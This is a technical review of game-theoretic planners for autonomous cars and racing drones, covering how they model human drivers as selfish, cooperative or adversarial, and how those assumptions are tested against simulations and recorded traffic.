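| Bonus for | What the autonomous car did | What the human drivers did |
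|---|---|---|
| A slower human | Merged in front of the human | Slowed down |
| A human further left or right | Blocked two of three lanes | Moved towards the free lane |
| The human crossing an intersection first | Backed up slightly | Went first more often |

All three effects were statistically significant, although the drivers did not follow the model's predictions exactly. The first result is unsurprising, because almost anyone brakes for a car that has just cut in. The third is more interesting, because backing up invited a response from drivers but did not force one. None of the three shows that influencing people this way improves traffic. Dragan reports that the car also earned more reward than when it treated people as obstacles, but this was measured by the car's own reward function.

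The original planner used one learned reward for every driver. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, dropped this assumption and had the car test the driver it meets. The car might inch forward at an intersection or nudge towards the next lane, then use the response to judge whether the driver is attentive. This identified drivers' characteristics more accurately than passive observation did, but it may annoy the drivers being tested.

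### A long game guiding a short one

Half a second is too short to plan a merge. M might need three seconds to draw level with a gap, so a planner with a half-second horizon accounts for the effort of accelerating but not the benefit of reaching the gap. Fisac and colleagues therefore combined two planning layers.

| | Strategic layer | Tactical layer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead | 5 seconds, in steps of 0.5 | 0.5 seconds, in steps of 0.1 |
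| Model of the cars | Relative position and speed, and position across the road | Detailed steering and acceleration |
| Model of the human | Responds imperfectly to the vehicle's current action | Chooses the best trajectory in response to the vehicle's plan |
| Result | A value for each traffic situation | The controls the vehicle carries out |

The strategic layer works backwards from the end of the five seconds in half-second steps. At each step, it goes through every situation on a grid (73,831 in the simpler version). For each action open to the vehicle, it calculates how likely the human is to respond in each possible way and what the vehicle would gain, then records the best action and its value. The tactical layer then adds the recorded value of the situation at the end of its short plan. Accelerating towards a gap becomes worthwhile because it leads to a high-value situation.

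The strategic game is a leader-follower game, in which the human chooses at each step after seeing the vehicle's current action. Fisac and colleagues call it a Stackelberg game, and Stefansson and colleagues, a group that includes four of the same researchers, describe their version in the same way. The strategic game can look like one in which both drivers choose simultaneously, because each keeps reacting to where the cars are and because the tactical layer uses iterative best response.

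However, the vehicle leads for only half a second at a time. The human sees one action, responds, and can make the vehicle reconsider at the next step, whereas in the 2016 planner the human accepts the vehicle's whole future trajectory as fixed.

Fisac and colleagues tested the planner on a simulated two-lane motorway with a simulated human driver. In an easy merge, the vehicle started ahead of the human. It merged slowly with the tactical layer alone and quickly with the combined planner. In a harder merge, the vehicle started behind the human. It overtook in both cases but merged only with the combined planner. In the third test, the vehicle started behind the human in the same lane. With the tactical layer alone, it accelerated, braked and stayed behind. With the combined planner, it changed lanes, reached 39.94 m/s, almost 5 m/s above its target speed, and moved back in front of the human.

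With a more detailed version of the strategic layer, the autonomous car first drove up close behind the human to pressure her to change lanes, which would be tailgating on a real road. If she stayed in her lane, the car overtook her in the other one.

The tests favoured assertive planners, because the vehicle's reward included being ahead of the human and success meant overtaking and merging in front. They also involved no real drivers. Stefansson and colleagues later put a person in a driving simulator, beside a convoy of four trucks that normally kept gaps of 9 metres. When an oncoming car threatened the driver, the truck behind widened its gap to let the driver in, but otherwise it discouraged cutting in. With only the short-horizon layer, the truck barely distinguished between the two situations. The designers still modelled the driver as self-interested, and the truck made room because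 they had included a heavy penalty for a crash between the driver and the oncoming car.

### Making a rival give way

The racing planner by Wang and colleagues extends one for drones, presented in *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing* (Spica, Falanga and colleagues, 2018). The drone planner scores each drone by its own progress along the track minus its rival's, which makes it competitive in the strict sense. Ordinary iterative best response loses this competitiveness because it holds the rival's trajectory fixed while planning for one drone, so the rival's progress is a constant and does not affect the choice. The planner then only maximizes the drone's own progress while avoiding collisions, as a merely self-interested driver would, and gains nothing by blocking the rival.

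Spica and colleagues restored the drone's reason to block its rival by adding a sensitivity term, which estimates how the rival's best achievable progress changes when the drone moves. The two drones interact only through the rule that they keep a minimum distance apart. Solving the rival's planning problem also gives $\mu$, the progress the rival would gain for each extra metre of room. If the drone moves $\delta$ metres further into the rival's way, the rival loses about $\mu\delta$ metres of progress. With $\mu = 0.5$, the rival loses about half a metre when the drone moves one metre into its way. If the drone loses only 0.2 metres of its own progress by moving, it gains on the rival. When the rival has plenty of room, $\mu$ is zero and the drone flies its fastest line.

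The planner ran 20 times a second. Spica and colleagues proved that if it converges, the plans satisfy necessary conditions for a Nash equilibrium. These conditions do not guarantee an equilibrium, because a plan can satisfy them when small changes would not improve it but a large one would. In *Game Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing*, a three-dimensional version raced more competitively with the sensitivity term than without it.

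Wang and colleagues adapted the method to cars, which cannot move sideways and can turn and accelerate only within limits. They raced it against a planner that did not use game theory, first in detailed simulations, then with two scale-model cars, and finally with a full-size car against a simulated opponent. The game-theoretic planner did significantly better. On a public road, M would use the sensitivity term to predict how much L will tolerate.

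### Planners in 2025 and 2026

Recent racing planners keep much of this structure but compute it differently. *SGTP* still finds best responses in turn, but for each one it simulates many control sequences in parallel on a graphics processor and keeps the best feasible trajectory. After predicting the opponents, it plans once more for its own car. In *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), Papuc, Peters and colleagues used a learned game-theoretic planner for drones. In a real flight, their drone overtook one whose planner used a constant-velocity prediction of its opponent. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) again splits the problem into two layers, with a leader-follower game over the cars' intentions at the top. It also adds rules of sportsmanship to the aim of winning.

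Work on ordinary traffic has focused more on uncertainty about the other driver. In their survey, Lin and Tian describe merging as an encounter between two self-interested drivers in which the vehicle must estimate whether the human will yield. Many planners do this with a Bayesian game, which assigns probabilities to different types of driver and updates them as the human speeds up or slows down.

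### Timid or pushy

A planner that assumes the other driver is self-interested may make the autonomous car wait or force its way in, depending on whether the planner treats that driver's plan as fixed or relies on the driver to avoid a crash. In a lane-change example from Sadigh and colleagues, the car merged behind the human when the planner treated the human as a moving obstacle, and ahead when it anticipated that the human would brake. Predicting how a planner will drive therefore requires knowing whom it expects to adapt, as well as whether it assumes drivers are selfish.

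Fisac and colleagues left the influence term out of their tactical layer in their main tests. When they included it, they found that the vehicle could be pushy. In the harder merge, it moved across before it had passed the human, and the cars collided. In some other situations, the term made no difference. The collision supports their objection to relying on the human to anticipate the vehicle's plan.

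The same reliance can also leave a vehicle stuck. Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and placed the vehicle behind a human driving at a constant 24 m/s. At every step, the planner predicted that she would accelerate as hard as possible to get out of the way. She did not, so the vehicle braked abruptly and stayed behind her. This happened because the planner overestimated how much she would accommodate the vehicle, though an observer might call the driving timid.

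The plan also depends on the planner's confidence in its model of the human. When Fisac and colleagues made the human's choices noisier in the strategic layer, the vehicle stopped overtaking once confidence fell below a certain level. The same effect appears in the merge if L chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta C_L}$, where $C_L$ is the action's cost to L in seconds and a higher $\beta$ means a more reliable driver. At $\beta = 0.05$, L yields 99.3% of the time if M goes, so M goes, because going costs it 0.7 seconds on average and waiting costs about 4.5. At $\beta = 0.01$, L is just as selfish but yields only 73% of the time, which raises the average cost of going to 27 seconds, so M waits.

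Spica and colleagues thought leader-follower planning could make vehicles too cautious, whereas Fisac and colleagues saw it as making them too aggressive. They can both be right, because the effect depends on the game. In a race where one side's gain is the other's loss, revealing a plan first can only help the rival, so the leader has to choose a plan that is safe against every response. In a merge, committing first takes away the other driver's good alternatives, so the leader can act more aggressively.

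Waiting can also cause harm. Wang and colleagues warn in their review of social interaction that a vehicle hesitating between yielding and passing can confuse other people and cause accidents or jams.

### Planning for the worst case

The most cautious planners treat the other driver as an adversary who does whatever is worst for the vehicle. On the social value orientation (SVO) scale, this is minus 90 degrees, which puts no weight on the driver's own reward and a negative weight on the vehicle's. Engineers assume this because a plan that is safe against an adversary is also safe against any other driver with the same physical abilities, not because they believe drivers behave this way.

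In the merge, the worst outcome for M is a crash (cost 100) if it goes, and L yielding pointlessly (cost 5) if it waits. A worst-case planner chooses the lower cost and waits, regardless of how many drivers would have let it in.

With moving cars, the planner needs the set of situations that an adversary could turn into a collision even if M responded as well as possible. Control engineers call this a reachable set. Computing it means solving a difficult equation over every combination of positions and speeds, which Spica and colleagues note often has to be done in advance. The planner then keeps the vehicle out of the set.

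In the earlier case, M enters the lane 30 metres ahead of L, at 18 m/s to L's 20. Under the intelligent driver model L brakes, but an adversarial L might accelerate at 2 m/s² while M manages only 1 m/s². The gap then shrinks by $2t + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds and closes after six seconds. To be certain of staying clear for ten seconds without leaving the lane, M would need a gap of 70 metres, which may never appear in dense traffic.

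Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how often drivers fail to brake and how bad a crash is. Waiting delays M by four seconds. Going causes no delay if L yields and a crash if L doesn't. If a crash counts as a 100-second delay, waiting is better on average only if more than 4% of drivers fail to yield. If it counts as 10,000 seconds, which is more realistic, the threshold falls to one driver in 2,500. Relying on drivers to brake therefore requires much stronger evidence than the observation that they usually do.

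Some methods are cautious without assuming the worst case. Wang's thesis, *Safe interactive motion planning for autonomous cars* (2021), lets a planner give extra weight to bad outcomes, which produced safer behaviour in simulated emergencies. Cheng's thesis, *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, assigns other road users a limited responsibility, learned from data, for avoiding collisions. For example, L might have to brake moderately for a car already in the lane, but not make an emergency stop. M could then enter smaller gaps, with a safety guarantee that holds as long as L brakes as required.

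## Planning among drivers assumed to cooperate

A planner can model cooperation by giving each driver a reward that puts some weight on other people's rewards, then predicting what that driver will choose. Alternatively, it can compute the best plan for the team and expect everyone to carry out their part. In the merge, both methods can lead M to go. Under the first, L yields because L would rather lose one second than make M lose four. Under the second, L yields because the team plan requires it, although nothing in the calculation gives L a reason to follow the plan.

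### A weight for each driver, or one plan for all

Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner (2018), in *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a simple form of weighting. Driver $i$ maximises

$$r^i_{\text{coop}} = r^i + \lambda \sum_{j \neq i} r^j$$

where $\lambda$ runs from 0 for an egoistic driver to 1 for a fully cooperative one. With two cars, $\lambda$ plays the same part as $\tan(\varphi)$ in social value orientation (SVO), so if L commits first, L lets M in when $\lambda$ is above a quarter. With more cars, the formula adds every neighbour's reward in full. A driver with $\lambda = 1$ therefore maximises the total reward, however many cars are nearby.

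This planner works without communication. It simulates many sequences of actions for all the cars and scores each car's possible actions by averaging over what the others might do at the same time. In one simulated test, three cars drove in a line with the slowest in front, all with $\lambda = 1$. The two faster cars planned to overtake, and the slowest planned to make room. In another test, an oncoming car approached a bottleneck at constant speed and ignored the planner's car. The planner had assumed that the oncoming driver would cooperate, but it replanned at every step, so its car went first when the oncoming car was slow and waited when it was fast.

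A planner can also estimate how much weight a human driver gives to others' interests relative to their own, known as social value orientation (SVO). *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes a merging controller that infers the driver's SVO during the merge and compensates if the driver is selfish. The tests used simulated drivers.

A team plan suits connected vehicles because they can agree on it and carry it out. The Society of Automotive Engineers distinguishes four levels of cooperation between vehicles: sharing their state, sharing their intentions, seeking agreement and following instructions. A human driver can share an intention by using an indicator, but can't agree to a five-second trajectory.

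*Toward Cooperative Driving in Mixed Traffic* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven planners in simulations of intersections without traffic lights. One was a coalition-game planner, which assumes that every vehicle will collaborate. When all the vehicles were connected and none had human drivers, none of the seven planners had any collisions. When between 12.5% and 62.5% of the vehicles had human drivers, the coalition-game planner had collisions in 9% to 18% of trials. Its assumption cannot explain every crash, because two planners of other kinds did worse when human drivers were most common.

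In some problems, prosocial drivers who choose separately reach the same result as they would under central control. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) proves this for route choice in a road network, provided that each extra car on a road adds at least as much delay as the one before. The equivalence does not hold for merging, where two such drivers can settle on the worse equilibrium.

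### How best response can erase cooperation

Even if drivers care about one another, a planner may fail to find the plans in which they help. In a 2021 paper on an autonomous ambulance, Buckman and colleagues prove that iterative best response, which optimises each vehicle's plan in turn, can completely ignore the drivers' concern for others.

They write driver $i$'s own reward as

$$R_i = P_i(x_i) + E_i(u_i) + C_i(x_i, x_j)$$

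where $x$ stands for a vehicle's positions and speeds, and $u$ for its steering and acceleration. $P_i$ rewards progress, $E_i$ penalises hard use of the controls, and $C_i$ is an optional cost that depends on both vehicles, such as a penalty for getting close. The lemma concerns two vehicles with no such shared cost. They still have to avoid colliding, but only as a limit on which plans are allowed.

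When driver $i$'s turn comes, the planner holds the other vehicle's plan fixed, which the bars indicate here:

$$V_i = \cos(\varphi)\left[P_i(x_i) + E_i(u_i)\right] + \sin(\varphi)\left[P_j(\bar x_j) + E_j(\bar u_j)\right]$$

Driver $i$ cannot change anything in the second bracket, so it is a constant and does not affect which plan is best. The remaining term is the driver's own reward multiplied by $\cos(\varphi)$. If $\cos(\varphi)$ is positive, the best plan is the one a self-interested driver would choose, so a driver at 45 degrees plans identically to one at 0 degrees.

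Buckman and colleagues state the lemma for every angle, but the last step of the proof requires $\cos(\varphi)$ to be positive, which is true only between minus 90 and 90 degrees. For an altruistic driver at exactly 90 degrees, the cosine is zero, so if the other driver's plan is fixed, the altruistic driver is indifferent between all the plans that avoid a collision and might choose any of them.

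The merge has a similar problem, even though its costs depend on both drivers' choices. If the planner starts from a plan in which M waits, L's best response at any angle from 0 to 90 degrees is to continue, and the planner stops at the worse equilibrium. The comparison leaves out the four seconds that L could save M, because saving them requires both plans to change.

Adding a shared cost helps only partly. Buckman and colleagues (2023) point out that a collision cost makes a driver consider the other vehicle's position but not how hard the other driver has to brake or steer. A driver might leave more room without planning to move aside for someone.

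### Imagining control of a neighbour

The remedy is to treat each driver, in the early rounds, as if they also controlled some of their neighbours. The planner chooses the driver's plan and those neighbours' plans together to maximise that driver's utility, then keeps only the driver's own plan. It includes fewer neighbours as the rounds go on, and by the end each driver is again optimising alone. This is a method of calculation and does not describe how people think.

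In the merge, when L is at 45 degrees and imagines controlling M, L compares all four outcomes instead of two and picks the best outcome for the team, in which M goes and L yields. The planner stores "yield" as L's plan and discards the imagined plan for M. On M's turn, M's best response to a yielding L is to go. In the final round, L again treats M's plan as fixed, and yielding is still best because going would cause a crash.

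L now chooses this outcome only when the angle is more than about 14 degrees, the same threshold as when L commits first. A self-interested L who imagines controlling M would make M wait.

The last rounds use ordinary best response, so the planner keeps a cooperative plan only if it is part of a Nash equilibrium. This gives the ambulance some protection, because no driver can gain by abandoning the plan the ambulance expects them to follow. The imagined rounds therefore mainly determine which equilibrium the planner reaches, as a better starting guess would.

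The outcome can depend on which driver imagines controlling the other. Buckman and colleagues let drivers imagine controlling only vehicles behind them, so that nobody plans on pushing the car in front out of the way. Suppose M is self-interested and slightly ahead of L. If M imagines controlling L, M will choose to go and have L yield. Yielding is L's best response to a car that is going, so imagined control can lead to a prediction that L yields even if L is self-interested too.

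### The ambulance simulations

Buckman and colleagues tested the method by simulating an ambulance on motorways with two or three lanes and 10 to 100 other vehicles. The ambulance planned only for its own progress. The other drivers were self-interested towards one another and had an angle of 0, 30, 45 or 90 degrees towards the ambulance. Each vehicle planned five seconds ahead and drove the first two seconds of that plan before planning again.

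In the larger simulations, each planning cycle had three rounds of best response. In the first two, vehicles planned with imagined control of up to two others. The ambulance went first in each round because it starts the interaction, by signalling an emergency or coming into view. Its first steering command stopped changing after two rounds, as did those of the six nearest cars after three. The plans therefore settled quickly in these simulations, although iterative best response does not guarantee this.

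The main experiment used heavy traffic on a two-lane road. Buckman and colleagues generated 10 random starting layouts, ran each with all four angles, and measured how far the ambulance travelled in 38 seconds.

| Other drivers' angle towards the ambulance | Mean distance | Median distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (self-interested) | 473 m | 467 m | 27 m |
| 30° | 501 m | 506 m | 13 m |
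| 45° (prosocial) | 506 m | 506 m | 0.2 m |
| 90° (altruistic) | 505 m | 506 m | 4 m |

On average, the ambulance travelled about 7% further among prosocial drivers than among self-interested ones. The paper reports 8%, which matches the difference between the medians. At its speed, the ambulance would cover the extra distance in about two and a half seconds.

The spread of results is more striking than the averages. Among prosocial drivers, the ambulance covered almost exactly 506 metres in 38 seconds every time. That is 13.3 m/s, presumably its speed when nothing is in its way. Among self-interested drivers, the distance depended on the starting layout, because the ambulance sometimes got stuck behind two cars driving side by side and neither driver had a reason to move over. Drivers could help without stopping, and those at 30 degrees already provided most of the benefit.

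A second experiment, with 18 longer simulations, varied the amount of traffic. In light traffic, the ambulance averaged 1,283 metres among both self-interested and prosocial drivers, since it could get past without help. In medium traffic, it averaged 1,223 metres among self-interested drivers and 1,280 among prosocial ones. In heavy traffic, the figures were 1,182 and 1,239. The gap was 57 metres in both medium and heavy traffic, although Buckman and colleagues write that it grows as traffic gets denser.

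The ambulance also got further when drivers imagined controlling more vehicles, or did so for more rounds. This supports the idea that imagined control, and not only the drivers' angles, produced the cooperation. The benefit may not carry over to ordinary driving. When Buckman and colleagues raised the number of vehicles drivers imagined controlling from one to two in their 2023 motorway simulations, the cars did slightly worse, possibly because planning for more vehicles at once made the solutions less stable.

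The 2021 paper has two baselines. In the rule-based one, the surrounding cars set their speed using the intelligent driver model and change lanes using a companion rule, MOBIL. MOBIL accounts for how much a lane change would make nearby cars brake, and a "politeness" setting controls how much that counts. The ambulance did worse among these cars than among drivers using imagined control, even self-interested ones, because the rules seldom produced the lane changes needed to let it past several cars. In the zero-sum baseline, the drivers are strictly competitive.

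Both baselines change how the surrounding cars behave, so they do not show how well different planners would do among the same drivers, which someone choosing a planner needs to know.

The main result is similarly limited because Buckman and colleagues made the simulated drivers prosocial and gave the ambulance their correct angles. The extra distance is what an ambulance gains if drivers are prosocial, but it is not evidence that they are. Buckman and colleagues cite research in which people became more cooperative in emergencies, so the assumption is more plausible for an ambulance than for an ordinary car like M.

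### A shared reward tested on people

Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, tried joint planning with human participants. An autonomous car and a human-driven car started in neighbouring lanes, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended, after 100 or 200 metres. The planner maximised

$$R_J = \alpha R_R + (1-\alpha) R_H$$

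where $R_R$ is the autonomous car's reward, $R_H$ is the human's, and $\alpha$ is a "selfishness factor". Each reward was mostly for being in the right lane, with a large penalty for a collision. The planner searched for the best combination of actions for both cars over the next six seconds, carried out the first of its own actions and searched again.

Because the planner chooses both cars' actions to maximise the same reward, $\alpha$ sets both the weight the autonomous car gives to the human's goal and the weight the planner assumes the human gives to the car's goal. At $\alpha = 1$, which Bansal and colleagues call selfish, the planner assumes an altruistic human who works entirely for the car's goal. The table converts each setting of $\alpha$ into SVO angles and gives the share of trials in which each driver failed to reach the right lane.

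| Selfishness factor | Car's own angle | Angle expected of the human | Human failed | Car failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0° | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 76° | 14° | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 56° | 34° | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 34° | 56° | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 14° | 76° | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0° | 90° | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues recruited 21 people, kept the 19 who had driving licences and recorded 325 trials. Participants did not know that the other car was autonomous. They changed lanes significantly faster when the car's selfishness was set to 0.6 than when it was set to 1, at which the car optimised only its own reward. More surprisingly, the car itself did at least as well at 0.4 and 0.6 as at 1.

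The paper's explanation is that the selfish planner had a wrong model of the human. It predicted that the human would help, and probably had to keep changing its plan when the human did not. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because each setting changed both the weight the car gave to the human's interests and its predictions of what the human would do. A car that gave those interests no weight but predicted the human correctly might have done just as well. The difference in failure rates, 2.1% versus 6.7%, also comes to only roughly three failures, since each setting had about 54 trials.

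Bansal and colleagues argue that, for this task, the selfish setting chooses the same plan for the car as the leader-follower planner by Sadigh and colleagues. Both rely on the human keeping clear, whether out of altruism, as in the selfish setting, or to avoid a crash, as in the leader-follower planner. A planner can therefore drive as if people were generous even when its designers think of them as selfish.

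The fully unselfish setting failed for a different reason. At $\alpha = 0$, the car gained nothing from reaching its own lane, so once the human had merged, many plans were equally good and the car steered back and forth between them. The altruistic driver in the lemma is indifferent in the same way. Participants rated this car the least considerate, although among the other settings they rated less selfish cars as more considerate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people call a driver considerate only if they also see the driver as rational. Ratings of safety showed no clear trend. The participants drove with a keyboard and saw the road from above.

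*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) also finds drawbacks to pure altruism in risk planning. In its test scenarios, a planner that minimised only other people's risk put its own car in significantly more danger than one that counted everyone's risk, and did not consistently make others much safer. Counting everyone's risk gave the best balance throughout.

### Correcting the plan for each driver

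Fang and colleagues designed a planner that starts from a cooperative plan and adjusts it when a human driver departs from it. They give each vehicle a utility with a part that depends only on its own actions and a part that it shares with each other vehicle:

$$u_i = s_i(a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} g_{ij}(a_i, a_j)$$

Here $a_i$ is vehicle $i$'s plan and $s_i$ covers its progress and comfort. The shared part $g_{ij}$ is the difference between the times at which the two vehicles would reach the point where their paths cross, so a larger value is safer. The planner maximises

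$$S = \sum_i s_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(a_i, a_j)$$

If one vehicle changes its plan and the rest do not, its utility and $S$ change by the same amount. The joint plan with the highest $S$ is therefore a Nash equilibrium. $S$ is a potential function, and a game that has one is a potential game. $S$ differs from the total utility, which counts each shared part twice, once for each vehicle that shares it.

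The merge also has a potential function. Expressed as a cost, it is 0 if M goes and L yields, 3 if M waits and L continues, 5 if M waits and L yields, and 99 if they crash. If M switches from going to waiting while L yields, for example, M's cost and the potential both rise by 5. The better equilibrium has the lowest potential, so a planner that minimises the potential will have M go. But M waiting while L continues remains an equilibrium. A human L does not know the potential function and can still continue if they expect M to wait.

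The planner keeps two adjustable weights for each human driver, one for the driver's own progress and comfort and the other for keeping clear of others. It compares the driver's actions with those in the cooperative plan, then changes the weights to reduce the difference. These weights are not the same as a social value orientation (SVO) angle, since a driver may keep clear out of caution rather than concern for anyone else. The planner also gives each vehicle a Shapley value, a game theory measure of how much a member contributes to a group's result. Vehicles in the middle of a conflict get more influence over the plan, and vehicles that have left the intersection get none.

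In one simulation, the planner let a connected car cross first because this was best for the traffic overall, but an approaching human driver kept accelerating. The cars collided without the adjustable weights, but with them the planner detected that the driver was putting speed first and slowed two connected cars to let the driver through.

Fang and colleagues ran 100 trials for each share of connected cars, and counted a trial as a success if nobody crashed and every vehicle cleared the intersection within 40 seconds. With 37.5% of vehicles connected, both adjustments together raised the success rate from 79% to 93%. With all vehicles connected, they raised it only from 96% to 99%, as one would expect if much of their benefit comes from handling human drivers. The full planner had collisions in 1% of trials when half or fewer of the vehicles were connected, and none when more than half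 were. Fang and colleagues simulated the human drivers with a game-theoretic model fitted to recordings from an intersection in Shanghai.

The field test used two or three real connected cars on a test site and several simulated human-driven cars. In a first run, two cars used an autonomous driving company's own software, and an experienced driver drove a third. All three braked hard at about the same time and blocked one another. The human driver left first, and the safety drivers in the other two eventually had to take over.

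Fang and colleagues then repeated the scenario with their planner and three added virtual cars. One virtual car did not slow down as planned, so the planner classed it as aggressive and held a real car back until it had passed. All the vehicles crossed without a deadlock. This shows that the planner can run on real cars, ten times a second, and adapt to an uncooperative vehicle. It is weaker evidence that the planner outperforms the company's software, because the human driver received a recommended speed from the planner, unlike the driver in the first run. The driver was free to ignore it and at first accelerated, but followed it after seeing several vehicles approach quickly.

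### Earlier merges and smaller gaps

Planners that assume cooperation typically merge earlier and accept smaller gaps, because they predict that other drivers will enlarge them. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* simulates cars 4 metres long that travel at around 5 m/s, sometimes less than 2 metres apart. If a merging car needs 8 metres (its own length plus 2 metres at each end) and the gap is 2 metres, the car behind the gap has to drop back 6 metres, which delays it by 1.2 seconds. A planner that predicts this can begin to move over, but it would have no gap to aim for if it predicted that the other car would hold its speed.

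Bae, Saxena and colleagues (2019) designed a planner for changing lanes in dense traffic (*Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Maneuver in Dense Traffic based on Model Predictive Control*). It generates random sequences of steering and acceleration, uses a neural network to predict how the surrounding drivers would respond to each, discards any sequence that would come too close to another car, and follows the best of those that remain. The planner does not model what drivers want. Its predictions that they will make room come from patterns of movement in the network's training data, and Bae and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers may respond differently.

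The 2019 reinforcement-learning study shows the effect of the assumption more directly, because it ran one planner with three assumptions about how readily drivers yield. Across 1,000 simulated merges for each version, the planner was fastest when it assumed that everyone would make room. It was slowest, and most often failed to merge within 50 seconds, when it assumed that nobody would. The simulated drivers varied in how readily they yielded, so each assumption was wrong for many of them, and all three versions crashed in well over 1% of merges.

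Expecting cooperation can delay a merge. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (Kruse, Yel et al., 2022) simulated a motorway merge in which the merging car started slightly ahead of a car in the lane and both were due to reach the merge point together. A planner that expected no cooperation accelerated into the space ahead of the other car. A planner that expected the other driver to yield had less need to accelerate and merged later, and it usually had to brake hard if the driver did not yield. Expecting cooperation saves the most time when there is no usable gap unless another driver makes one, but that is also when the plan depends most on that driver.

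## Which assumption better predicts recorded driving

An assumption about other drivers helps a planner only if people drive as it predicts. Researchers test such assumptions against recordings of ordinary traffic, usually filmed from drones or buildings. They give a driver model the cars' positions and speeds at one moment, use it to predict the next few seconds, and measure how far the predicted positions are from the real ones.

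Two studies seem to disagree. Schwarting and colleagues predicted motorway merges more accurately when their model let drivers care about one another. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model of self-interested drivers predicted city traffic more accurately than one in which all drivers minimised the group's total cost.

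### What a fair test needs

Driver models contain adjustable numbers, such as a driver's preferred speed or how strongly the driver dislikes braking, and researchers choose the values that best reproduce a set of recordings. A model with more of these numbers can usually fit the same recordings more closely, even if its account of drivers is wrong. A model with a separate number for every tenth of a second could reproduce any recording exactly but could not predict a new one. A fair test therefore uses held-out drivers, meaning drivers whose recordings were not used in the fitting.

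The models also need equal information. Results from the self-interested model by Khakpour and colleagues show how much this matters:

| Vehicles | What the model knew in advance | Mean position error |
|---|---|---|
| 819 used for fitting | End point and arrival time | 1.00 m |
| 96 held out | End point and arrival time | 2.47 m |
| 96 held out | End point only | 4.33 m |
| 96 held out | Route only | 7.42 m |

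The error more than doubled for new drivers, then tripled with less information about where and when each car would finish. A poor model given the end point could easily predict more accurately than a good one given only the route.

The models should also differ only in the assumption being tested. If one model assumes selfish drivers and uses a car-following formula, while another assumes considerate drivers and uses a neural network, a difference in accuracy could come from either the assumption about drivers or the type of model. Ideally, both use the same reward terms and solution method, and researchers fit each separately so that neither uses parameter values chosen to suit the other.

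Even then, the recordings must include encounters in which the two assumptions lead to different predictions. In the merge, a self-interested L and a prosocial L both yield once M is already going, so a recording of L braking at that point is not evidence for one assumption over the other. Many such recordings would make the two models look equally good.

The distance between the predicted and recorded paths is not a sufficient measure either. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, point out that a predicted path can lie close to the real one and still run into a car in the next lane. They recommend first checking whether the model predicts the right manoeuvre, and only then comparing gaps and timing.

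They applied this to a replica of the self-interested driver model from the 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues. Using drone recordings of German motorways, they fitted separate reward weights to each of 3,279 lane changes. They then put each modelled driver back into the scene its weights were fitted to, given the surrounding cars' actual future movements. Only 40% changed lanes as the human had. About 27% hit another car, 15% left the road and 18% stayed behind the car in front.

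This result counts against the model, but it is weak evidence against the assumption that drivers are self-interested, because leaving the road doesn't serve a driver's own interests either. The replica planned only a fifth of a second ahead, and a model with such a short planning horizon might fail whatever its drivers' motives.

### Estimating a driver's angle

Schwarting and colleagues predict trajectories by computing a Nash equilibrium, which requires a social value orientation (SVO) angle for each driver. A driver cannot report their angle to the car behind, so the method estimates it from how they move. It takes a range of candidate angles, predicts the driver's trajectory under each, and compares the predictions with what the driver did. Each candidate angle $\varphi$ gets a weight that depends on the distance $d(\varphi)$ between its prediction and the observed trajectory:

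$$w(\varphi) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{d(\varphi)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The number $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the match gets worse.

Suppose L travels 18.5 metres in one second of the merge. The model predicts 20 metres for a self-interested L, who holds their speed, and 18 metres for a prosocial L, who eases off to let M in. The predictions are wrong by 1.5 and 0.5 metres. If $\sigma$ is 1 metre, the weights are 0.32 and 0.88, so the prosocial candidate gets 73% of the total. Averaging the two angles with these weights gives an estimate of about 33 degrees.

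The comparison is informative only when the angle affects the prediction. If M is far away, both candidates predict that L will travel 20 metres, so they get equal weight whatever L does. Schwarting and colleagues show this in a simulated merge with another driver whose true angle was 80 degrees. The estimate was poor at first, quickly approached 80 degrees as the cars competed for the same space, and drifted away again after the merge. The simulated driver followed the model, so this shows that the method can recover the angle of a driver who behaves that way, but people may not choose their actions like this.

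### Ninety-two motorway merges

Schwarting and colleagues tested the model on human drivers using 92 merges from a ramp into congested traffic, taken from NGSIM, a US government collection of motorway recordings. In the baseline, each driver planned for themselves and treated the others as obstacles that would keep to their lanes. The other three versions used the game, with different angles.

The published errors are squared distances relative to the baseline. Squaring exaggerates differences, so the table also gives the square roots.

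| Model | Relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Other cars as obstacles | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| Game, all drivers self-interested | 0.947 | 0.97 |
| Game, best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Game, angle updated during the merge | 0.753 | 0.87 |

Schwarting and colleagues emphasise the 25% reduction in squared error from the baseline to the model with the updated angle. About five percentage points of this came from modelling the merge as a game, and the rest came from the angles. Compared with the self-interested game, updating the angle lowered the squared error by about 20%, which is equivalent to lowering the typical distance by about 11%.

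The versions with angles also have an extra adjustable parameter. In the fixed-angle version, this was the angle, set separately to the best value for each merge. If "best" means the smallest error over the whole merge, this version could not have done worse than the self-interested one, because 0 degrees was among its options. Some of its 13% advantage in squared error would then come from choosing the angle with the whole merge already known.

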